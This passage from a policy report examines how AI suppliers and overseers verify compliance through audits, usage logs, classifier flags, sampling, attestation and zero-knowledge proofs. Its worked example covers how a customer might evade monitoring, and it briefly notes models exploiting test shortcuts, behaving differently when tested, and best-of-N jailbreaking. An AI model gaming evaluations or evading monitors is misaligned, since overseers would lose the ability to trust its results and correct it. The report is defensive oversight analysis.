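| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal signals, interviews, repeats of the company's tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
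| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 the paper recommended level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from more of them, but the paper says openly how little the cheaper audits can detect.

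The levels help most with wording a conclusion. After a level 1 audit, the auditor can report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence of a certain ability. After level 2, it can add that it repeated the company's own tests and that the company followed its release procedure for this model. Neither result shows that the company is safe, because it may be using a riskier model internally or may connect the audited model to new tools a week later. A conclusion should therefore name the version, settings and date, and lapse when any of them changes materially.

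Most outside evaluators do not get even level 1 access. Brundage and colleagues found that most had the same access as ordinary users, and that some struggled with tight limits on queries or with models that changed during testing. Evaluators also get little time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes better access for some assessors, who received early versions of GPT-5, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's reasoning.

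The effort put into a test also affects the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text it processes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and scores were still rising at the highest budget. A low score on a small budget is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do.

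Scores can be too high as well. The evaluation group METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers removed the successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

A system may behave differently when it detects a test, and a company may prepare for an inspection it expects. The results therefore generalise only to the extent that the test resembled ordinary use.

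### Government inspectors and private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under the supervision of a public body.

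For advanced AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially grey-box and white-box ones. Private auditors could handle black-box tests and reviews of governance and security. This division is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the study examined who carries out audits, not how well the audits work. The division would also require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the EU, far more than the AI Office has for advanced models.

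OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its testing work with the American and British government institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. But Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to match the industry's speed.

A public inspectorate without enough experts may hand its work back to the company it inspects. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had delegated certification of 96 percent of the aircraft's parts to Boeing. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

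A private auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. The best-known example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could therefore end up auditing work it had helped to design, and an unwelcome finding could have cost it both fees.

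The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed after the scandal, reduced such conflicts and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. But clients still pay for their audits, and the board's inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about carelessness and box-ticking. This history shows how dependence on a client can corrupt an audit, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Some financial rules treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An AI auditor would find it hard to stay below that threshold because there are only a few leading developers, but it could do so by also working for other kinds of company.

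Paying inspectors through a third party weakens their financial link to the companies they inspect. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. Payments could also go through a fund run by a regulator, or through insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

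Who chooses the auditor matters at least as much as who holds the money. If a company pays into a fund but still picks its own auditor, the auditor has the same reason to please the company. An industry association is also poorly suited to hold such a fund. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), itself an industry association, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm companies' evaluations and build confidence in their safety claims, whereas an overseer may need someone to challenge those evaluations and claims. Insurers have little reason to investigate harms that their policies exclude, and some are already moving to exclude harms from AI.

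An auditor that takes no money from a company still needs the company's permission to test its next model. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors whatever they find, and some decline the money, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite. Changing who pays auditors therefore doesn't, on its own, remove the pressure to please the company so that they are invited back. A right of access set by law or contract protects them from that pressure.

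### A minimum audit clause

Publication is likely to be the hardest term to negotiate. OpenAI has published contract extracts that require assessors to get its written approval before they publish and that treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A company has good reason to check a report for secrets and factual errors, but a general power of approval also lets it withhold findings that are correct and embarrassing. The clause below separates the check from that general power.

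Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing standards under which an auditor who cannot get the evidence draws an adverse conclusion. They recommend the same response when an AI company refuses access without adequate justification. Without such a rule, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse than to cooperate.

The time limits in this draft are starting points, and a lawyer should adapt the wording to the contract and local law. On a classified network, the auditor would need a security clearance, and the public summary might have to shrink to one line for each limit.

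1. Scope. The overseer chooses an auditor from a list that both parties approved at signing. Each party pays half of a fixed fee in advance, into an account that neither controls. The auditor may check compliance with every limit in this contract, for every version of the system in use under it. If the auditor finds signs of a breach elsewhere in the system, it may extend the audit after giving its reasons in writing.
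2. Notice. The overseer gives 20 working days' notice of a routine audit, and two working days' notice if it has a specific reason to suspect a breach. The overseen party keeps the records listed in the schedule from the first day of use and deletes none of them after receiving notice.
3. Access. For at least 20 working days, the overseen party provides each permission listed in the schedule, such as queries without filters, output probabilities, named records and interviews with staff in named roles. It keeps the tested version unchanged and provides evidence that this is the version in use. It does not observe the auditor's tests, keep them or train a model on them. The auditor keeps the overseen party's secrets confidential and is liable for leaks.
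4. Publication. The overseer receives the full report. The overseen party has ten working days to identify factual errors and trade secrets, but it may not change or block the conclusions. The auditor then publishes a summary that states the scope, the access it received, what it could not examine, its conclusions and who paid. An arbitrator named in this contract settles disputes over redactions within ten working days.
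5. Refusal. If the overseen party refuses or delays access, it gives its reasons in writing within two working days, and the same arbitrator rules within ten. If the arbitrator finds the reasons inadequate and the refusal continues, the auditor records it in the published summary and treats the affected claim of compliance as unproven. The overseer may then suspend the permissions that depend on that claim until the auditor has had access.

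## Monitoring how a system is used: logs, automated flags and staff on site

Monitoring covers the months between audits, but it helps an overseer only if a prohibited request reaches someone who recognises it and can act on it.

### From a request to a warning

Suppose an employee of the agency in the invented example sends the model a prohibited request. Six things have to happen before the supplier can act:

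1. Software records the prompt, the answer, the time and the account.
2. It stores the record on a server, which may belong to the agency, the supplier or a third party.
3. The record survives, although whoever administers the server can usually alter or delete it.
4. A classifier flags the request, judging it alone or together with others.
5. A reviewer, who may be a person or another program, reads the request and decides whether it looks like a breach.
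6. The reviewer's conclusion reaches someone at the supplier who has the authority to act.

Microsoft runs a chain like this for AI models it sells through its Azure cloud. Filters check prompts and answers in real time, and separate software looks for signs of recurring abuse. If this software finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's requests. Another AI model usually reviews the sample first, and employees do so if necessary. Employees need a manager's approval and can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern.

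When another company sells access to a model, the model's developer may be unable to see how it is used. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure but does not make customers' prompts and the models' answers available to OpenAI. If an Azure customer misused one of these models, OpenAI would depend on Microsoft to notice and report it.

An AI agent, which carries out tasks by operating other software, needs a fuller record than a chatbot. *Article 14 at runtime*, a European Commission forum post promoting an open-source monitoring tool, gives the example of an agent that can read, export and delete data. Each action may be routine, but in sequence they look like theft. A log of only the user's instruction would not show that sequence.

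### What is left in each kind of deployment

How much of the chain a supplier can count on depends on who runs the servers. In a private cloud, the customer controls the servers, but these are connected to the internet, so the supplier could receive a feed if both sides agreed.

| Step | Supplier's cloud | Customer's private cloud | Air-gapped network | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Supplier can record every request | Customer decides, unless the contract requires a log | As in a private cloud | User decides |
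| Storage | Supplier's servers | Customer's servers | Customer's servers, inside the network | User's own machine, if anywhere |
| Power to alter or delete | Supplier | Customer | Customer | User |
| Flagging | Supplier's classifiers, which it can update at any time | Supplier's classifiers, if the customer runs them | Classifiers that came with the model; updates need the customer's approval | None that the user cannot remove |
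| Review | Supplier's staff | Customer's staff, and the supplier's if the contract admits them | Customer's staff, and cleared supplier staff if the customer admits them | Nobody, unless the user chooses |
| Notice | Supplier learns directly | Supplier learns through an agreed feed | Supplier learns only what the customer releases | Supplier learns nothing |

The supplier loses most of its control when the system moves to a private cloud, even before any air gap, because the customer then decides what to record and can delete the records. An air gap also removes the live feed and slows updates. With Claude Gov, monitoring went no further than flagging because Anthropic could not see the risk scores.

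A disconnected system can still require some contact with its supplier. Microsoft's preview terms for AI services that customers run in containers (packaged software on machines they control) cover disconnected containers and refer to an annual reactivation. A supplier could refuse to reactivate a system until it received a usage report. It might wait up to a year for each report, but that is better than receiving none.

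### Custody of the log

If the agency's administrators keep the log, they can delete the 100 lines that matter. *Article 14 at runtime* recommends a log to which software can only add entries, linked by hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone deletes line 500, the hash in line 501 won't match line 499, which now comes before it.

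According to the post, chaining log entries by hash exposes tampering without a trusted third party. But an agency that controls the whole log could delete an entry and recalculate every later hash. The supplier can guard against this by collecting the latest hash every evening, because a rebuilt chain would not match the hashes the supplier already holds. A hash contains nothing readable, so even the operators of an air-gapped network might agree to release one. The agency could still send its prohibited requests to a second copy of the model that keeps no log.

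Anthropic and OpenAI have designed systems that leave the log with the customer while the supplier's software analyses it. In the design described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the log in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen passwords. They send flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

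OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to take action against the customer, but it sees the underlying requests only if the customer chooses to share them.

Both designs work when the customer is the victim of the misuse. A bank, for example, wants to know at once if a thief is using an employee's account. But if the customer itself is breaking the limit, a flag sent only to the customer warns the offender. The agency in the example would learn that its project had been flagged, and the supplier would not. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the company receiving a copy of the flags. A supplier that wants to enforce a limit against its customer should ask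 for at least OpenAI's arrangement, plus a right to see the flagged requests if the customer's explanation is inadequate.

An independent custodian could also hold the log and release specific entries only when an arbitrator, or both parties together, asked for them. This would keep the supplier from browsing the customer's records and the customer from deleting evidence. On a classified network the custodian would need security clearances, so the only realistic candidates may be other parts of the government.

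### Why a prompt may not show its purpose

Two employees of the agency can give the model identical prompts even though the contract forbids only one of their projects. Each uploads two lists and asks the model to match them by name and date of birth, then add current addresses. One is an auditor comparing benefit payments with death records. The other, whose project is forbidden, is comparing people identified at a protest with location data from a commercial broker.

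A reviewer would need information from outside the prompt. The user's role helps a little, since auditors routinely match records, but it doesn't help if staff share accounts or an integrator's platform sends every request under one name. The source of the data helps more, because benefit payments and purchased location data suggest different projects. A case number would let the reviewer check whether the audit exists and covers the people on the lists. An employee could use a real audit's number for something else, so someone with access to the case files has to check a few of them.

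Microsoft already offers some of this. Under preview terms, customers of its Azure OpenAI service can attach user identifiers to requests, and Microsoft can then report possible abuse by individual user. Those reports go to the customer, so a supplier in the invented example would have to negotiate for its own copy.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same gap along the whole supply chain. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, while users know their own plans but may be unaware of the weaknesses. Microsoft funded the research, which is relevant because the paper discusses how to divide responsibility between suppliers and users, but this point is hard to dispute.

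Looking at many requests together reveals some kinds of misuse much better than others. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Hundreds of near-identical prompts are suspicious whatever the attacker's aim. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes OpenAI's Houze on requests that look like ordinary research individually but could together reveal an attempted cyberattack. Surveillance is harder to detect this way, because a busy audit department also legitimately matches records hundreds of times a month.

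### How many requests someone has to read

Suppose the agency gives the supplier access to its complete log, and the supplier reads 1,000 of the month's 1,000,000 requests, chosen at random. Each of the 100 prohibited requests has a 99.9 percent chance of not being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all 100 is 0.999 to the power of 100, or 90.5 percent, so the supplier has only a 9.5 percent chance of reading even one.

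With *s* for the share of requests read and *k* for the number of prohibited ones, the formula is:

chance of meeting at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

| Requests read | Time at one minute each | Chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 hours | 39% |
| 10,000 | 167 hours | 63% |
| 30,000 | 500 hours | 95% |

Five hundred hours is a month's work for about three people, whereas reading everything would take about a hundred. The chance of finding a prohibited request depends on how common such requests are, and hardly at all on total traffic. If one request in 10,000 were prohibited, a sample of 30,000 would still have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one, even in a month with ten million requests. But if only ten of the agency's million requests were prohibited, the supplier would have to read about 260,000 for the same chance.

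A supplier that reads 1,000 random requests every month for a year has a 70 percent chance of finding a prohibited one, provided the breach continues at the same rate. Fresh random samples are independent of each other, unlike repeated interviews with the same employees. The supplier must draw the samples itself, because an agency that chose the requests could leave out the incriminating ones.

These figures also assume that readers recognise a prohibited request when they see it. If they can tell the purpose from the wording only half the time, 30,000 readings give a 78 percent chance of detection instead of 95 percent, and about 58,000 are needed to reach 95 percent again.

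### When most of the flags are false

Suppose a system receives a million requests, 100 of them prohibited, and a classifier catches 99 percent of prohibited requests but wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted ones. It will flag 99 prohibited requests and 9,999 permitted ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of those 10,098 flags is correct, because permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones by almost 10,000 to one.

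Even so, the classifier saves a lot of reading. One person could read every flagged request in about 168 hours, a month's full-time work. Reading a random 300 of them takes five hours and has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one prohibited request. Without the classifier, someone would have to read 30,000 requests to have the same chance.

Someone has to read the flags, because the total number is almost useless for detecting a breach. A compliant agency would produce about 10,000 flags a month, and an agency in breach about 10,098. Chance alone often moves the total by 100, and ordinary changes in workload would move it further. A supplier that receives only a monthly count could therefore miss the breach indefinitely. However, a month with no flags at all would suggest that someone had switched the classifier off.

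Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would leave about 1,000 false flags, and one flag in 11 would be genuine. A false alarm rate that low may be achievable for requests with distinctive content, such as instructions for making a weapon. But for the two employees matching lists, a classifier given only the prompts cannot distinguish the permitted request from the prohibited one, however well its makers train it. Any claimed accuracy should come from tests on traffic like the customer's own.

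Readers also get tired, and someone who has dismissed 200 false flags in a row may dismiss the next one without much thought. According to *Article 14 at runtime*, neither an unread log file nor a review queue that flags every event amounts to effective oversight. The supplier can check whether its readers are paying attention by adding a few known prohibited requests to their queue.

### Supplier staff on the customer's site

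One person can read a month's flags, so a supplier could reasonably send a cleared employee to read them on an air-gapped network. Existing arrangements do not clearly give anyone that job. OpenAI promises to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop" on its Pentagon work, which could mean that they read flags every morning or that they attend a meeting once a month.

A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but the customer still decides which ones they need for the job. An engineer repairing a slow server may see that server's prompts for an afternoon. If the engineer saw 1,000 random requests in a month, the chance of seeing a prohibited one would again be 9.5 percent. It would probably be lower, because a customer with something to hide can keep the engineer away from it.

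An engineer who notices a breach may not be allowed to tell anyone who can act on it. The engineer cannot share the details with a manager who lacks clearance, and an executive who has clearance may be unable to explain to the board why the company should give up a valuable contract.

The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing on standard statements before work begins. Each month the employee would send the supplier one of three statements: no suspected breach, a suspected breach of a numbered limit, or unable to check. The customer would have approved the wording, so that sending a statement revealed no operational detail. If none arrived, the supplier would treat the month as unchecked.

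Dependence on the customer is harder to fix. The customer can end an employee's posting by withdrawing their access, and the employer stands to lose the customer's business. People who work beside a customer's staff every day may also come to share their view of what is acceptable. Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf reported this kind of pressure, and Microsoft came to doubt what its staff in Israel had told headquarters about a military customer.

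Monitoring that depends on the customer's goodwill is likely to stop during a serious dispute, when the supplier needs it most. According to thezvi, the terms that Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated before their talks failed included assurances about on-site engineers.

A supplier that wants a monitor should appoint someone other than the engineers responsible for keeping the customer satisfied. The contract should give the monitor read-only access to the flags and to a random sample of the log. It should let the customer remove the monitor only for a stated security reason, and require the customer to admit a replacement within a few days.

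### The privacy objection

A customer that follows every rule can still have good reasons to refuse monitoring. Prompts may contain medical records, legal advice or unpublished financial results. Many of the people in those records have no relationship with the supplier and never agreed to let its employees read about them. Storing prompts also creates another copy that a thief could steal or a court could demand. If the contract forbids surveillance, it is somewhat awkward to enforce it by having a private company read everything a public agency writes.

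The companies Anthropic consulted gave it practical examples of this. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and only their own staff have the training and permission to handle them. If a company adds a supplier that stores sensitive data, it may also have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts.

The sampling figures show that monitoring can be effective without anyone reading everything, which answers part of the objection. A supplier that reads 300 flagged requests a month sees 0.03 percent of the agency's requests. On average, 297 of those 300 will be innocent, but some of the innocent ones are likely to be sensitive, because a classifier for surveillance will flag requests about people.

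Aggregate analysis can reduce the reading further if it groups flags by user. Suppose the agency has 1,000 employees who each make 1,000 requests a month. Someone who sends only permitted requests will get about ten false flags. An employee who sends all 100 prohibited requests will get about 108: 99 genuine flags and nine false ones. The supplier could spot that employee from a list of code numbers and totals, without reading any prompts, and then ask the agency to explain. This works badly if 100 employees send one prohibited request each, because their totals rise only from about ten to 11. An honest auditor who matches records all day may also have a high total, so a high total justifies only asking for an explanation.

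Deleting logs quickly limits how much a thief could take, but it destroys evidence that the next audit may need. A sensible compromise is to delete unflagged requests after 30 days and keep flagged ones until the next audit. In the example, that would preserve about 1 percent of a year's traffic. The contract should suspend deletion as soon as either side gives notice of a suspected breach.

Customers also need a way to check on the reviewers. Anthropic logs each time an employee opens retained data from its most capable models, and reviewers cannot alter or suppress the log. A customer or an independent custodian should be able to see it, because otherwise the customer has only the supplier's word that employees weren't browsing the data.

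### Current terms and exemptions

The large suppliers all monitor for abuse by default, and all exempt some customers from part of that monitoring. OpenAI can keep its API logs beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if the company needs them to protect its services or other people. A customer with OpenAI's approval can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention, which both keep the content of prompts and answers out of those logs. The customer is then responsible for making its users follow OpenAI's policies.

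Anthropic made its retention rules stricter in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires that prompts and answers from these models and their successors be kept for at least 30 days, including on other companies' clouds. At first, this ruled out zero retention for these models. Anthropic now offers zero retention to eligible customers that use the Fable models in internal business applications, until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready.

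| Service | Usual monitoring | Exemption | What continues under the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Content and classifier results kept for up to 30 days | Content left out of the logs, with OpenAI's approval | Automated checks; review of images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
| Claude Fable models | Content kept for at least 30 days, with automated review | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers' internal use | Real-time classifiers and enforcement |
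| Azure, commercial cloud | Automated review; flagged content may go to human reviewers | No storage for human review, with Microsoft's approval | Automated review, which can lead to limits on access |
| Azure Government, as of July 2025 | Automated filters, but only some abuse monitoring | Reduced monitoring is the standard arrangement | Automated filters; the customer must detect misuse |

Microsoft says customers of Azure's commercial cloud must apply for the exemption from human review, and warns that its detection may be less accurate without such review. It leaves government customers responsible for taking reasonable measures to detect and stop their own breaches of its terms. That rule is workable for catching a rogue employee, but it offers little protection if the agency's leadership ordered the prohibited use.

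In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies, but the policies have since become more similar. Anthropic is building a way to leave logs with the customer, while OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, OpenAI may keep the requests its classifiers flag and have employees read them. It notifies the customer in writing beforehand. The notice is fair to honest customers and may make dishonest ones stop, but it also gives dishonest customers time to move their work elsewhere before OpenAI has collected any evidence.

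An overseer that relies on a supplier's standard monitoring should check whether the customer is exempt from it. On Azure's commercial service, the check takes a few minutes. If Microsoft has turned off storage for human review, the customer's settings show "ContentLogging" set to "false". Otherwise, the entry does not appear. An auditor can ask the customer to open that page during a visit.

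## Verifying compliance when the content must stay secret

The agency may have classified information to protect, as well as the private data in its requests. The supplier has secrets too, such as the model's weights and the details of its classifier. A verification method has to let the supplier check a claim like "we made no prohibited requests in March" without either side learning much else.

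An inspector needs to check for undeclared uses as well as the agency's declared use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for uses of computing. An inspector might confirm that all the requests in the agency's log were permitted and still not know about a second server that keeps no log. Finding that server requires other evidence, such as an inventory of the agency's machines or a tip from an employee.

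### Inspectors, sealed logs and custodians

The methods that are ready now rely on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical access can often replace technology nobody has built yet. An inspector who is allowed to read the code on a machine does not need to infer from outside what the machine is doing. To protect what inspectors learn, the survey suggests they could live on site and have limited communication with their home country.

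A contract can let an inspector with a security clearance read a sample of the log inside the agency's building and release only a conclusion. Both sides should approve the inspector and fix the questions in advance, because even short answers can reveal secret content. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 20 can single out one request among a million, since 2 to the power of 20 is slightly more than a million. An overseer that could choose each question after hearing the last answer could therefore work out the content.

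*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) treats secure facilities and tight limits on questions as obstacles to making outside scrutiny routine. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may also struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that is running.

A sealed log stays unread until there is a reason to open it. Each evening the agency encrypts the day's log, gives the file to a custodian and gives the key to an arbitrator. Neither can read the log alone, and the agency cannot stop them from opening it together. Soon after the contract starts, they should open the log from one randomly chosen day to check that the agency has not handed over an unreadable file or the wrong key.

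The triggers for opening a log should be events that an outsider can recognise without seeing the content, such as a missing monthly statement, a gap in the log, or a signed allegation from an employee. "Reasonable suspicion" is a poor trigger because the parties would dispute what is reasonable.

Triggers miss any breach that nobody notices, so the contract should also provide for random openings. Suppose the agency makes all its prohibited requests on one day each month, and an inspector opens two randomly chosen days out of every 30. The inspector has a 6.7 percent chance of opening the right day in a single month and about a 56 percent chance of doing so at least once over a year.

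A custodian with computers could also check whether the log is accurate. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that both sides trust, where a verifier re-runs a small part of the declared work and compares the results. If the agency's log records that a model gave a certain answer, the custodian can run the same model with the same input and settings. Matching answers support the tested entries but cannot reveal entries that the agency left out. Small differences between machines can also change a model's output, so the parties must agree on how close a match must be.

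### Attestation

Attestation replaces some of the trust in a person with trust in a chip. It relies on an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that the operator's software cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can find out what an enclave is running:

1. Measuring the software. As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control.
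2. Signing the measurement. The chip puts the hashes into a report and signs it with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate vouching for that key.
3. Checking the signature. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones. It also checks that the report includes a random number it has just sent, because the agency could otherwise present an old report.

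The verifier needs to know which hashes to expect. If the source code is public and compiles to exactly the same file every time, anyone can compile it and calculate the hashes. Otherwise, the verifier could tell that the software had not changed, but not what it was. The program must also exclude remote login, because an administrator who logged in after the measurement could change what was running.

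In the invented example, the supplier could write a program that takes each request, runs the model and the classifier, and adds an entry to the log. Every morning somebody would carry the supplier's random number into the agency's building and bring the signed report out. The supplier would learn that its program was loaded on that server without seeing any requests.

NVIDIA sells attestation for its chips, and Intel describes a joint arrangement in which each company's service checks its own part of the machine. Scher and Thiergart found that the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 chips worked with only one chip at a time, which ruled out the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer version that covers several chips and encrypts the links between them.

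#### What a signed report leaves open

A valid attestation report identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is trustworthy. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's version of attestation, warns that a program with a hidden back door gets a report as valid as any other. The report also doesn't show why someone ran the program or whether a second server is running another copy of the model.

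A supplier whose customer owns the server has a more awkward problem. According to Asad and colleagues, the design protects against a dishonest administrator but assumes that whoever physically holds the machine will not attack the hardware. Researchers have shown that such attacks are practical. Others exploited firmware flaws in first-generation AMD chips to extract the secret behind the signatures, which allowed them to forge reports. A bank renting space from a large cloud company can probably accept this risk. In the example, the agency holds the server and is the party under suspicion, so the supplier would also need seals, cameras or a host that neither side controls.

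#### Tests with real secrets

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which the evaluator needed to keep its questions secret and the developer needed to keep its model secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that evaluators usually have to reveal their test questions to the developer or persuade the developer to hand over the model. Even a well-meaning developer may train on the questions by accident.

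The pilot put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the questions into an enclave on an H100 chip in Google's cloud. The industry group MLCommons, working with the research institute AVERI, supplied one set of questions, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied another. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions. Trask and colleagues estimated the extra computing at less than 5 percent.

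Both sides also had code they wanted to keep private, which is a problem if each has to approve everything that runs. The system lets a party hide part of its code, but the hidden part may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other party can therefore approve the code without reading all of it.

An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used an old public model and five rows from a public dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither organisation had entrusted a real secret to the system. The 2026 pilot is much better evidence that companies will accept this arrangement. But Google both supplied the model and owned the cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust Google not to attack its own hardware. An evaluator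 that distrusted Google would want someone else to host the test.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing a model's audit result in a permanent log. When a customer later used the model, a second signed report would show that it was the version the auditors had tested.

Attestation can also show that a safeguard ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put an AI agent and an open-source filter into an enclave, which signed a report for each answer. They then tampered with the filter's code, the report or the answer 210 times, and verification detected every attempt. Responses took 34 percent longer on average.

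But the content filter in the paper's tests caught only 54 percent of unsafe material. The filter's code is public, so a developer could also look for inputs that get past it. The paper therefore warns against advertising such a report as proof of safety. For the supplier in the example, a signed report that the classifier ran is useful, but the detection probability still depends on the classifier.

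### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to her, and their owner claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the owner can always tell. If they are the same, the owner has to guess and will be right half the time. After ten rounds, a bluffer has about a one in 1,000 chance of answering correctly every time, and the inspector still doesn't know which ball is red.

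For an AI model, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer can then prove that a particular answer came from those weights. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by model layer, so many computers can work on it at once, and has the verifier check the commitment against the model's announced identity. The agency could also prove, without revealing a request, that the agreed classifier had passed it. Unlike attestation, these proofs require no trust in a chipmaker or whoever holds the server.

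The obstacle is the amount of computing that proofs require. *DiFR* (2025) called current methods impractical for production. At the rates it cites, proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. Work from 2026 reports lower computing requirements. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing system, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested small models on ordinary processors, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports the fastest times for larger models.

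| Source | Model | What the proof covered | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR* | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One token | 2,646 seconds |
| *DiFR* | Llama 2, 13 billion | One pass through the model | 803 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama 2, 7 billion | One inference | 388 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, under 1 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Four models of 1 to 2 billion | 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds |
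| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

The comparison is rough because the systems used different hardware and covered different amounts of text. Also, all these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

If the agency used a model with 13 billion parameters and each proof took 131 seconds, proving a million requests would keep about 50 machines busy for a month. The supplier could instead demand proofs for 300 logged answers picked at random, which would take one machine about 11 hours. If one answer in 100 had come from a different model, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

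*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a faster check. The developer commits to every step of a calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and the verifier then asks to see a few steps chosen at random. Verification takes 12 milliseconds instead of more than two seconds. But each check reveals some of the model's weights and internal values, so it is less suitable for a developer that must keep everything secret.

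### Chips and data centres

Agreements between states are harder to verify because a government may spend billions to evade them. Proposals for verifying them focus on chips, which are easier to count than programs. A typical aim is to show that nobody is using a large data centre to train a model above an agreed size.

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to develop, assuming strong political support:

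| Method | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Operators who report what they own, where it is and any sale | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Inspectors, and an identifier on each chip | Under 1 year |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Special network equipment, inspections and cameras | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring what enters and leaves a site | Fences, gates and cameras under joint control | Under 2 years |
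| Tamper-evident chips | Seals and video surveillance, and temporary access to fit them | 1 to 5 years |
| Re-running part of the declared work | Detailed records, and a data centre both sides trust | 1 to 5 years |
| Proof that the tested model is the deployed one | Attestation on chips that can resist a state | 1 to 4 years |
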